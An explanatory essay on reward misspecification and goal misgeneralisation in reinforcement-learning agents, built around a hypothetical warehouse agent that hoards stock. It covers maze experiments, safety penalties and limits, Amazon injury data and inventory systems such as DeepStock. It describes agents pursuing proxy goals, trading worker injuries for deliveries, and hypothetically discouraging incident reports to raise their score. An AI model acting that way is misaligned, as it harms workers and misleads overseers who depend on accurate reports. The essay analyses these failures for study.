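The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels that the agent later meets, so the agent's regret on that mix cannot exceed the worst case. Because the policy can see which level it is on, one policy can be perfect on all of them, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero.

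An adversary that looks for low scores instead of high regret could pick days with no orders, on which every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were impossible to solve.

### What the method achieved, and where it failed

The theorem assumes a perfect adversary, which the experiments could only approximate. One method samples levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates for training. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the stored levels and tests the altered levels. In the warehouse, ACCEL might rearrange the shelves from a quiet day but keep the same stock and orders.

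Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training in three mazes, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They then tested each agent only on distinguishing levels.

- In the first maze the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner regardless, until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked below that.
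- In the second the cheese usually lay on a dish. Ordinary training worked from about 1%, and the regret-based methods coped with rarer exceptions. With ordinary training, 1,500 million steps of experience did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.
- The third was a version of Keys and Chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training again needed about 10%.

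So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. An owner who relied on that result and added one quiet day in 50 might still get an agent that hoards stock.

In Keys and Chests, the outcome depended on how the adversary estimated regret. The estimate requires the best possible score on a level, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained in two ways. The first was to calculate it exactly, with a program that compared 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect the keys and chests. With exact scores, ACCEL avoided the failure in all three mazes at every share above zero that they tested, down to one level in 100,000. The second was to use the highest score the agent had reached on that level, and with this method ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training.

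For example, suppose the warehouse agent has hoarded stock on every quiet day so far and has never delivered more than 2 orders. Its best and latest scores are both 0.4, so the estimated regret is zero, though the real regret is 0.6. The adversary therefore rates quiet days as useless for training and switches to other days. Similarly, agents in the game seldom reached a high score by chance on levels with few chests. In a real warehouse, the best possible score for a day would be hard to calculate exactly.

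The number of keys these agents held is evidence that they were hoarding and not just lost. Only three chests could open on a test level, so an agent with more than three keys was collecting too many. Agents from training runs that led to low reward also tended to end up with more keys.

All the methods failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough. If training contained none, the adversary could find them only by creating them through its edits. ACCEL succeeded even without any in training when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it change the numbers of keys and chests. A warehouse owner would likewise need a simulator that can produce quiet days and a reward that is still correct on them.

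The guarantee is also weaker if the agent cannot observe what kind of day it is. It may have to decide how much stock to bring in before it knows how many customers will order, and then no policy can be perfect on every day. If every policy has a regret of at least 0.2 on the hardest mix of days, minimax regret training need not reduce regret below 0.2 on easier mixes.

### One behaviour, many goals

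All of this assumes that an observer can tell what goal an agent has, but an agent's behaviour is always consistent with more than one goal. The hoarder could be aiming to bring in stock, clear the dock or leave the suppliers with nothing. Shah and colleagues accept this. They define a goal relative to a setting, so there is no unique goal for behaviour to reveal, and they do not claim that the system represents a goal internally or wants anything.

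Further tests can rule out some candidate goals. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same system pointed to different goals. In the warehouse, the owner could have staff move everything on the dock into a skip. This would achieve the goal of an agent trying only to empty the dock, but not of one trying to build up stock.

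A more serious version of the objection is that any behaviour is ideal for some goal, if only the goal of doing exactly that. An agent that wandered at random would then have a goal, and the distinction from capability failure would collapse. Both definitions are meant to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues weigh goals against devices under a prior, and Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task that the system does almost perfectly. Both approaches leave room for judgement about which goals are plausible or trivial, which is a real weakness in borderline cases. The hoarder is a clear case, because "bring in all the stock" is a simple goal that predicts what the agent will do on its next quiet day.

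Armstrong and colleagues use this ambiguity in an algorithm that looks at new levels without rewards, finds two goals that both fit the training data, and shows a person an example of each. After the person chose once between them, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both goals without that answer. The algorithm belongs to the researchers' own company, Aligned AI, and they tested it only on this game, so the figures are weak evidence of how it would perform in other settings.

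### Scoring the failure with the training reward

The owner can find out whether the reward was at fault, without knowing the agent's exact goal, by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the reward from training. Langosco and colleagues point out that bad behaviour still scores well if the reward was misspecified, but scores badly if the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

| Reward in training | What the agent does | Its score | Best possible score |
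|---|---|---|---|
| Units in stock overnight | Keeps 100, ships nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Safe deliveries | Brings in 10, delivers 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Safe deliveries | Cannot read the new labels, delivers nothing | 0 | 5 |

The first agent already earns the maximum reward, so the owner has to change the reward. More varied training would only make this agent better at keeping stock. The second agent needs training on quiet days rather than a new reward, because the existing reward already ranks its behaviour correctly.

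The third agent also scores badly, so the owner cannot tell from a low score alone whether the problem is goal misgeneralisation or a capability failure. To tell them apart, the owner can check whether the agent is doing something else well, or give it a little extra training and see whether it soon fills all five orders. The distinction is not sharp, because a little training might also teach the agent the new labels, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

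The agent's score has to be compared with the best possible score in the new conditions. On a day with two orders, a score of 2 would be perfect. In Keys and Chests, an agent that collects surplus keys first may still open every chest, only later, so its score may be slightly below the best. A reward can also have a flaw that didn't show up in training. If storage did cost money and the reward left it out, an agent that filled the building and shipped every order would still get the best possible score, and the fault would be in the reward.

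Sometimes nobody knows how a behaviour would have been rewarded in training, so it is unclear whether the reward or the learned goal was at fault. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though its developers had used human ratings to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. If the model had met few harmful questions in training, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first and might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed. A warehouse owner who rewards an agent by rating each day's work, but has never rated a quiet day, would have the same difficulty explaining what the agent does on one.

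## Safe delivery as a separate requirement

An owner who finds an agent hoarding stock might replace "maximise stock" with "maximise deliveries". The agent would start shipping, but the new objective would not require it to ship safely.

### Fast and careful dispatch

Suppose the agent can send goods out in two ways. Fast dispatch ships 10 units a day, and each unit has a 2% chance of causing a harmful incident, such as a crushed hand. Careful dispatch ships 8 units a day and lowers that chance to 0.1%. The agent buys only what it ships, so there is no holding cost. An incident costs the owner as much as 100 deliveries bring in.

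| Dispatch | Units shipped | Expected incidents a day | Cost of incidents | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | −10 |
| Careful | 8 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

An agent that maximises deliveries chooses fast dispatch, which makes 10 deliveries where careful dispatch makes 8. Fast dispatch causes an incident every five days on average, compared with one every 125 days under careful dispatch, and the owner would lose less by closing the warehouse than by running it this way.

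Harm of this kind is a negative side effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. This need not be due to a lack of skill. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on artint.info, points out that if a delivery robot is told to be as quick as possible, the optimal behaviour may include such damage. In the warehouse, two extra deliveries a day cost the owner 19.2 in additional incidents.

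### The size of the penalty

The owner could subtract a penalty $p$ from the reward for each incident. The agent's expected daily score would then be

$$\text{fast: } 10 - 0.2p \qquad \text{careful: } 8 - 0.008p$$

Careful dispatch scores higher only if $0.192p$ exceeds 2, so the penalty $p$ must be above about 10.4 deliveries. With a penalty of 10, the agent would behave exactly as if there were no penalty, even though one incident would cancel out a full day's deliveries.

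A penalty can also be too high. Above 1,000 deliveries per incident, even careful dispatch scores below zero, and the agent does best by shipping nothing. Between 10.4 and 1,000 it chooses careful dispatch, so an owner who guessed 50 or 500 instead of 100 would get the same result. This range is wide because the agent has only two ways to ship. If it could choose from many speeds, the exact penalty would matter more.

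Adding the penalty to the old stock objective does not discourage hoarding. An agent that ships nothing has no delivery accidents, so it still scores 100. With a penalty of 100, an agent that refills to 100 units each morning scores 91.2 if it ships 8 units carefully (92 minus 0.8 for incidents) and 70 if it ships 10 units fast (90 minus 20). The penalty makes hoarding more attractive by comparison, so the owner needs to reward deliveries as well as penalise harm.

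### A limit instead of a price

Some owners will not want to say how many deliveries an injury is worth. They can set a limit on incidents instead. The usual mathematical form is a constrained Markov decision process, which has the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning plus a separate cost and a budget for it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the problem as

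$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in an episode, $J_C$ is its expected total cost and $d$ is the budget. In the warehouse, let an episode be one day, the reward be units shipped and the cost be the number of incidents.

Suppose the owner allows 0.05 expected incidents a day. Fast dispatch on its own breaks the limit and careful dispatch stays far below it, so the agent does best with a mixture. If it uses fast dispatch for a share $x$ of days, it reaches the limit when

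$$0.2x + 0.008(1 - x) = 0.05$$

which gives $x \approx 0.22$, or 7 days in every 32. It ships about 8.4 units a day on average. Those 7 days account for seven eighths of all incidents.

If an incident really costs 100 deliveries, this limit is too loose. True value is only 3.4, less than half of what careful dispatch alone would achieve. The agent treats the limit as an allowance and uses all of it:

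| Limit on expected incidents a day | Best policy under the limit | Units shipped | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always fast | 10 | −10 |
| 0.05 | Fast on 22% of days, otherwise careful | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.008 | Always careful | 8 | 7.2 |
| 0.004 | Careful on half of days, otherwise nothing | 4 | 3.6 |
| 0 | Ship nothing | 0 | 0 |

A common way to train an agent under a limit is to maximise $J_R(\pi) - \lambda(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty that rises while incidents exceed the budget. In the warehouse it would settle at 10.4, the penalty at which fast and careful dispatch score the same. The limit selects the 22% mixture, but a fixed penalty of 10.4 could not, because every mixture would score equally well.

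An owner who sets a limit on incidents is still trading injuries against deliveries. Between limits of 0.008 and 0.2, each additional incident permitted allows about 10.4 more deliveries. An owner who chooses 0.05 over 0.008 accepts that trade, perhaps without having calculated it.

### What an average can hide

Under a limit on the number of incidents, a bruise counts the same as a death. Weighting each incident by its severity helps, but an average can still hide rare disasters. For example, one warehouse might lose 100 deliveries to an incident on one day in 20, while another loses 5,000 to a fire on one day in 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 5 deliveries a day. *SteinGate* (2026) observes that a policy can meet a limit on expected cost by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

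Tetteh and Fleming therefore measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, known as the conditional value at risk. In their example, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is 100.

This measure depends on how far into the tail one looks. The warehouse with frequent incidents and the one with rare fires both average 50 over their worst 10% of days. Over the worst 0.1%, the averages are 100 and 5,000, but estimating them would take thousands of days of records. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that rare events also make learning harder, because they leave little data about the cost of some actions. Even high-risk fast dispatch would get through a one-day trial without an incident about 82% of the time.

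Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three tasks in which a simulated robot steers around hazards, each with a cost budget of 25. On one task, three of the algorithms earned high rewards but had mean costs of 47 to 52, exceeding the budget even on average. A fourth kept its mean cost to 19, but earned about a ninth as much reward, and its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across all three tasks, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

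None of the 17 sets of results from the same task, including one from an unconstrained agent, kept the robot's worst tenth of episodes within budget. As the constraints tightened, the robot's reward fell towards zero, but the dangerous episodes continued. With some simulated running robots, several methods kept the worst tenth within budget without giving up much reward. In those tasks, each step above a speed threshold counted against the budget.

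Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control of the tail depends on whether a policy can reliably be both safe and productive in the same episode. The explanation is tentative, since some results rest on a single training run. It fits the warehouse, where the limit reduces output only slightly because careful dispatch is an option. If the only alternative to fast dispatch were to ship nothing, a limit of 0.05 would allow fast dispatch on one day in four and an average of 2.5 units a day.

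### Incidents that nobody records

A limit restrains the agent only if people report incidents. Suppose staff report half of them. A limit of 0.05 reported incidents a day then permits 0.1 real ones, and the agent uses fast dispatch on nearly half of its days. It ships about 9 units, and true value falls to −1. A penalty would have to double, to more than 20.8 per reported incident, to have any effect. An agent that could discourage reports would have a new way to raise its score without making deliveries safer.

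American employers face a version of this problem. They must record an injury for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, if it needs more than first aid or leads to outcomes such as missed days or restricted work. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon's warehouses by the committee's Democratic majority staff, describes pressure on safety staff to keep recordable injuries down. It reproduces a company slide that appears to recommend giving an injured worker light duty only on the day of the injury. Light duty limited to that day does not make an injury recordable. OSHA found that one New York warehouse had failed to record 11 qualifying injuries in about six weeks.

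Amazon denies hiding injuries or delaying outside treatment. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that a six-month OSHA investigation had found no intentional or systemic errors (*Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers*, 2024). The New York citation shows that one site's records were incomplete, but not why.

### Harms that nobody listed

Even perfect records include only the harms that someone thought to count. A dispatch agent might block a fire exit with pallets or keep lorries running all night beside flats. Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can identify and penalise every disruption, and discuss more general ways to discourage side effects.

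The designer could penalise any change from the starting state, but this would give the agent a reason to resist other people's changes, and it might stop staff from rearranging the shelves. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But then every delivery counts as a side effect, and doing nothing can be dangerous, for example when a robot stops while carrying a heavy box. A known safe policy makes a better baseline. If someone has already established that careful dispatch is safe, the owner could start from it and let the agent look for improvements.

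Another proposal is to penalise the agent's influence over its surroundings, so that it avoids positions from which it could easily do damage. Amodei and colleagues discuss a measure of influence called empowerment, which captures how precisely an agent controls what happens but not how much is at stake. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. Penalising empowerment could even lead an agent to break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

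Designers might also train a penalty for side effects across many tasks. Robots that paint, clean or run a factory should all avoid knocking things over, so what one robot learns could help another. Amodei and colleagues propose these as research directions and report no experiments on them.

### Pace and injuries in real warehouses

The incident rates of 2% and 0.1% are invented, but the assumption that faster work causes more harm can be tested. Much of the evidence concerns Amazon. It is about targets that managers set for human workers, so it doesn't show how a trained agent would behave.

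The HELP Committee's staff interviewed 135 current and former workers. Some described skipping safety steps, such as using a ladder properly or asking for help with a heavy item, to keep up with the required pace. These workers faced a human version of the agent's choice between fast and careful dispatch. Interviews with people who came forward can show how pace might lead to injury, but not how often it does. Fortune (2023) reported a survey in which workers who struggled to keep pace were more likely to have been injured, but their injuries may have made it harder for them to keep up.

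Injury rates are higher at Amazon's warehouses than in the rest of the industry, but the comparison does not explain why. The committee calculated 6.54 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2023, against 4.8 for all American warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 employees. Amazon prefers the comparison with large sites because its warehouses have an average of 1,400 employees. The committee objects that Amazon runs about two-thirds of the country's large warehouses, so the figure for large sites largely reflects Amazon's own injuries.

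#### Amazon's internal studies

In early 2020, Amazon's total injury rate fell 40% below its 2019 level. An internal team called Project Soteria analysed 42 possible factors, using data on about 423,000 workers. It concluded that two pandemic policies, pausing discipline for slow work and allowing more time off, had reduced injuries. According to the HELP Committee, Amazon's leaders declined to keep the policies and asked for proposals that would not reduce productivity.

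The team then looked for the highest work rate that would keep the likelihood of injury below a threshold, a constraint of the same form as the limit on incidents. It calculated that Amazon could raise the rate for workers who pick items at robotic sites from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries, if it also staffed the sites fully, offered far more unpaid time off and issued many more disciplinary warnings. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan. In a calculation of this kind, the safety gained from extra staff and rest is used to increase speed instead of reducing injuries.

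The pandemic changed much else in the warehouses at the same time, which weakens Soteria's causal claim. An Amazon economist testified that the team had not controlled for confounding factors. In 2022 another internal team, Core AI, disputed that speed caused injuries and found lower injury rates among faster workers. But Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so the slow workers in its data may have included people who were already hurt. It also had no data on the rate managers expected, only on how fast people worked, and it acknowledged that a high target might make workers rush and get injured.

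Trials that change the work itself can be more informative. In 2021, a Washington warehouse moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of their shift, and muscle and joint disorders fell by half. The pickers' average rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour, but was above 300 by the end of the trial. The trial covered only one site for three months, and rotation changes workers' movements as well as their pace, but the results suggest that improving safety does not always reduce output.

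A project called Elderwand estimated that pickers should handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their backs, but they averaged 2,398. Amazon says its pilot of forced breaks was ineffective. However, according to testimony its lawyers cited, the software could not enforce the limit, and the HELP Committee notes that the planned trial was too small to measure any effect on injuries. The pilot therefore does not show whether the limit itself would work.

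#### Faster deliveries and more robots

Amazon's main reply to the Senate report is that its deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28%. It attributes the speed to storing goods closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. This is good evidence that a business can deliver faster without more injuries, but it doesn't show whether working faster injures the person who packs the box, because delivery speed is not the same as work rate.

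Amazon later reported that the recordable incident rate at its US warehouses fell 39% between 2019 and 2025. Starting from 2019 makes the decline look larger, since the HELP Committee found that the rate that year was 24% higher than in 2017. The rate of serious injuries at Amazon's warehouses was still high in 2024, at nearly double the rate elsewhere in the industry, according to an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition.

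International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, which compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses using pre-pandemic records. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. The study is observational, and Amazon's robots have changed since.

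The effect of a limit on injuries would depend on which injuries it counted. If a conventional site had 5 severe and 5 non-severe injuries a year, a robotic site would have 3 severe and about 9 non-severe, based on those percentages. The total would rise from 10 to about 12, so the conventional site could more easily meet a limit on all injuries, while the robotic site could more easily meet a limit on severe ones.

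Not every comparison finds fewer severe injuries at robotic sites. OnLabor cites raw figures for 2019 in which Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54% more than its other sites. These figures do not adjust for other differences between warehouses, and the two analyses may define a serious injury differently.

#### What regulators found

OSHA announced in *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers* (2023) that it had cited Amazon over ergonomic hazards. In December 2024 the US Department of Labor announced a settlement that requires ergonomic measures across the company. ISHN's *In First-of-its-Kind Move, OSHA Settles With Amazon Over Hazardous Working Conditions* (2024) put the payment at $145,000. The settlement closed the cases without determining whether the pace of work caused injuries.

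Washington State argued that claim at a hearing and lost. According to Amazon's account, relayed by Claims Journal (2024), the judge found too little evidence that the pace was hazardous. The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that an appeals board agreed Amazon had not put workers at increased risk, though the state planned to go to court. The decision counts against the claim about pace at the warehouses in that case but does not cover the rest of Amazon's network.

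Other disputes concern whether workers know their targets. California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 under its law on warehouse quotas. Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that New York's labour department opened an investigation in November 2026 after workers complained that Amazon had not given them their quotas in writing. One worker said that supervisors asked for 150 units an hour, while managers called 250 the new normal in messages. Amazon says it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas. Without a record of what managers asked for, researchers can compare injuries with how fast people worked, but not with the targets.

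## What inventory systems in use are told to optimise

Companies do not usually tell their inventory software to hold as much stock as possible. The standard objective charges for two errors: orders that the warehouse cannot fill and goods left on the shelf. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, write it as a loss that the system should minimise:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \Big( b\,\max(d_t - I_t,\, 0) + h\,\max(I_t - d_t,\, 0) \Big)$$

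Here $I_t$ is the stock available on day $t$, $d_t$ is demand, $b$ is the penalty for each unit of unmet demand and $h$ is the holding cost.

One more unit of stock saves $b$ if demand turns out to exceed the stock, and costs $h$ if it does not. The best stock level is therefore the smallest $S$ for which

$$P(D \le S) \ge \frac{b}{b+h}$$

In the warehouse where customers ask for 5 or 15 units, a missed delivery costs 1 and storing a unit overnight costs 0.01. The ratio is 0.99, so the system should open each day with 15 units. Refilling to 100 would add 0.85 a day in storage costs without increasing deliveries.

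The formula calculates unmet demand from the stock level, on the assumption that the warehouse ships whatever it can. An agent that had 100 units and refused to fill 10 orders would incur no penalty, because $\max(10 - 100, 0)$ is zero. This does no harm while the software only decides what to buy. If it also controlled dispatch, the designer would have to count the goods shipped.

Amazon has used a different objective. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, reward their system with the cash flow in each period:

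$$R_t = p_t \min(D_t, I_t) - c_t\, a_t$$

where $p_t$ is the selling price, $c_t$ the purchase cost and $a_t$ the number of units ordered. This formula has no separate charge for storage. Stock is still expensive, because the system discounts later cash by a factor $\gamma$ per period, so buying a unit one period too early costs $(1-\gamma)c$. With a purchase cost of 10 and $\gamma = 0.999$, that comes to 0.01, the holding cost in the warehouse example. But if the designer used the long-run average of the same cash flow, the system would lose nothing by keeping 90 spare units forever, since it pays for them only once.

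Both companies also have to estimate demand, because a shop that sells its last unit at noon has no record of what the afternoon's customers wanted. Amazon looks at how many people viewed the product's page while it was out of stock, and Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, extrapolates from the time stock ran out. Without such a correction, a warehouse that sold all of its 10 units would record a demand of 10 even if customers had wanted 15. A system that learned from those records would keep ordering 10, and the records would not show the mistake.

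### DeepStock at Tmall

DeepStock orders stock for Tmall, Alibaba's shopping platform. As of October 2025 it covered every product that Alibaba itself sells there, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Xie and colleagues, some of whom work for Alibaba, explain that $b$ and $h$ are hard to quantify, partly because unmet demand is hidden. Alibaba therefore uses the stockout rate and turnover time instead. Turnover time is average overnight stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days a unit stays in the warehouse.

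DeepStock minimises a weighted sum of stockout rate and turnover time. In the company's tests, one percentage point of stockout rate counted as much as about two days of turnover time.

The system is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It uses about 190 features, including forecasts, promotions and delivery times, to set a target for total stock, including goods on their way. It then orders any shortfall between that target and what the warehouse already has or expects. Xie and colleagues found that building in this rule, along with one that ties orders to past and forecast demand, made training faster and improved the results. The rules allow hoarding, since the network could in principle set any target, but the penalty for turnover time discourages it.

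### How the weight changes the stock level

The choice of weight can matter a great deal. Suppose that in every 1,000 days, customers ask for 10 units on 975 days, 50 units on 20 days and 90 units on 5 days. The warehouse can restock every morning. The agent minimises

$$w \times \text{stockout rate in points} + \text{turnover time in days}$$

where $w$ is the number of days of turnover time that one point of stockouts is worth. Only three opening stocks are worth considering, each one unit above a level of demand, because a shelf that is exactly empty at closing time counts as a stockout.

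| Opening stock | Stockout rate | Turnover time (days) | Loss if $w=1$ | Loss if $w=2$ | Loss if $w=10$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.5% | 0.10 | 2.60 | 5.10 | 25.10 | 10.02 |
| 51 | 0.5% | 3.63 | 4.13 | 4.63 | 8.63 | 10.61 |
| 91 | 0% | 7.13 | 7.13 | 7.13 | 7.13 | 10.40 |

True value is again a day's deliveries minus 0.01 for each unit left overnight. The agent chooses 11 units when the weight $w$ is 1, 51 when $w$ is 2 and 91 when $w$ is 10. Its choice changes from 11 to 51 at a weight of about 1.8, and from 51 to 91 at about 7.

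Alibaba's weight of 2 happens to suit this owner. With a weight of 10, the agent would keep an average of 80 units overnight in a building that holds 100, because that would minimise the loss it was given, even though that loss includes a charge for stock. This would cost the owner 0.20 a day, and a weight of 1 would cost 0.59. Both are small compared with the 11 that the owner loses in the original example, where the agent maximises stock by keeping 100 units and shipping nothing.

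The stockout rate doesn't reflect how many orders the warehouse misses in a day, and changing its weight can't fix that. If the warehouse opens with 11 units, it misses 39 orders on some days and 79 on others, but each of those days counts as one stockout. Neither measure covers broken goods or injured staff, so other rules have to cover safety.

### Did DeepStock reduce stock?

In July 2024 Alibaba tried the system on 10% of its imported products. Their stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and their turnover time by 9.53 days, relative to the changes in the other 90% over the same period. If one percentage point of stockouts counts as two days of turnover time, the combined gain equals about 11 days.

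However, Alibaba had picked products with poor stock levels and plenty of room to improve. Some would probably have recovered anyway, for instance as old surplus sold off, and comparing them with healthier products does not correct for this. The pilot shows that the system can work on difficult products, but 9.53 days is an unreliable estimate of its effect on a typical one.

The rollout in April 2025 covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones, which left few products for comparison. Alibaba therefore simulated what its previous algorithms would have done that month, using the actual ordering intervals and delivery times. Turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. The best-selling domestic products had the largest reduction, about four days. Alibaba estimates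 that stock fell by 350 million yuan, assuming it normally holds 5 billion, and that this saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

This comparison sets DeepStock's real results against simulated results for the old algorithms, so any error in the simulator affects only the old algorithms' results. If the simulator ignored suppliers who send less than the company ordered, for example, the old algorithms would look better than they were, and the real gain would be larger than one or two days. If it underestimated how much customers would have bought from better-stocked shelves, the old algorithms would look worse than they were. A one-day error could erase or double the gain for imports, depending on its direction. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists reliance on accurate simulators as one of the general limits on what reinforcement learning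 has achieved.

Alibaba could check the simulator by running DeepStock through it for the same month and comparing the output with what happened. Randomly assigning products to the old and new systems would be a better test. In July and August 2025, turnover time for imports was 20% lower than a year earlier, but Xie and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed too. The evidence that DeepStock lowered stock is fairly good, because every comparison suggests it did, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

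### When the reward omits the cost of deliveries

An objective can include the costs of stock and shortages but omit another cost the owner pays. Gajcin and colleagues simulated inventory management in two-week episodes, with demand averaging 30 units a day. The reward counted sales, the cost of goods and a penalty for running short, but not the cost of delivery, so the agent had no reason to combine its orders.

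Their method, ITERS, corrects the reward in rounds:

1. The agent trains for 10,000 steps on the current reward.
2. A user looks at ten of its best episodes and marks any stretch of behaviour they dislike, in this case seven days with more than five orders. The user also gives the reason as a simple rule.
3. A program generates 10,000 random stretches that fit the rule, so that a single mark provides many examples.
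4. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user has marked behaviour of that kind.
5. The prediction becomes a penalty in the next round.

The corrected reward is

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, m_t$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the original reward, $m_t$ is the predicted number of marks for the last seven days, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Behaviour that the user keeps marking attracts a growing penalty.

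With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent matched one trained on the full reward within 30 rounds and needed only 4.34 marked stretches on average. Values of 0.1 and 0.2 also worked, but more slowly, and 0.01 was too weak. The "user" was a program that always applied the five-order rule. A real owner would first have to notice that the deliveries were a problem, and Gajcin and colleagues left a study with people for future work.

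The rule is itself only a proxy for the cost of deliveries. In a warehouse that ships 10 units a day, suppose each delivery from a supplier costs 1 and storage costs 0.01 per unit per night:

| Orders per week | Delivery cost | Storage cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

If a user objects only to plans with more than five orders a week, the cost falls from 7 to 5.2 and the user has no further objections, although ordering twice a week would cost 2.9. The cheapest plan keeps about 13 units a night on average and the most expensive plan in the table keeps none, so an owner who judged the agent by how little stock it kept would have preferred the most expensive plan.

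Alibaba's two measures also leave out delivery costs. But the company typically reviews each product only every four or seven days, so its ordering schedule limits the number of deliveries even though the objective does not. Managers can also change the weights by setting targets for availability and turnover, which the system automatically converts into rewards. This can correct the weight of a cost already in the objective, but it can't account for a cost the objective leaves out.

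### Language models in the beer game

Language models can manage stock from an objective written in plain words, without being trained for the job. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests them on the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next one up the chain. Shipments take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Every player pays for stock on hand and for unfilled orders, and their shared aim is the lowest total cost. Customers order 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

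Each model played 30 games of 25 weeks under identical conditions:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |

Without training, Qwen's average cost was 77% lower than that of student teams, and GPT-5 mini's was 33% lower. These are small or older models, so the figures may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

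Total cost combines surplus and shortage, so a high figure alone does not prove that an agent overstocked. But Long and colleagues describe agents that reacted to running out by ordering far too much, often without counting goods already on their way. For example, suppose the shelves are empty, demand is 8 units a week, and goods arrive two weeks after the agent orders them. Each week the agent orders enough to clear its backlog and cover the next week, but does not count earlier orders that have yet to arrive. It orders 16 units, then 24, then 16, and ends the fifth week with an unintended surplus of 16 units, or two weeks' demand.

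The agents' orders varied between games even when customers asked for exactly 4 units every week, and they varied more the further up the supply chain an agent was. Asking the model for each decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the orders more consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, since this method would have removed random noise.

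The wording of the objective mattered for weaker models. When the researchers replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%, while those of more advanced models hardly changed. Surplus stock counts as a cost under both instructions, so GPT-4o mini seems to have had trouble turning the general one into a plan.

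A spending cap also cut costs, by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. This is useful to an owner but does not show why the agents overordered, because a cap limits orders whether an agent is hoarding stock or panic buying.

Qwen's improvement after training on the game's own costs does not rule out goal misgeneralisation, because Shah and colleagues count a system as capable if a little training is enough. The variation between games is better evidence that the untrained models lacked skill. An agent that competently pursued stock would build it up in every game, but the standard deviation of these models' costs ranged from 26% to 52% of the average.

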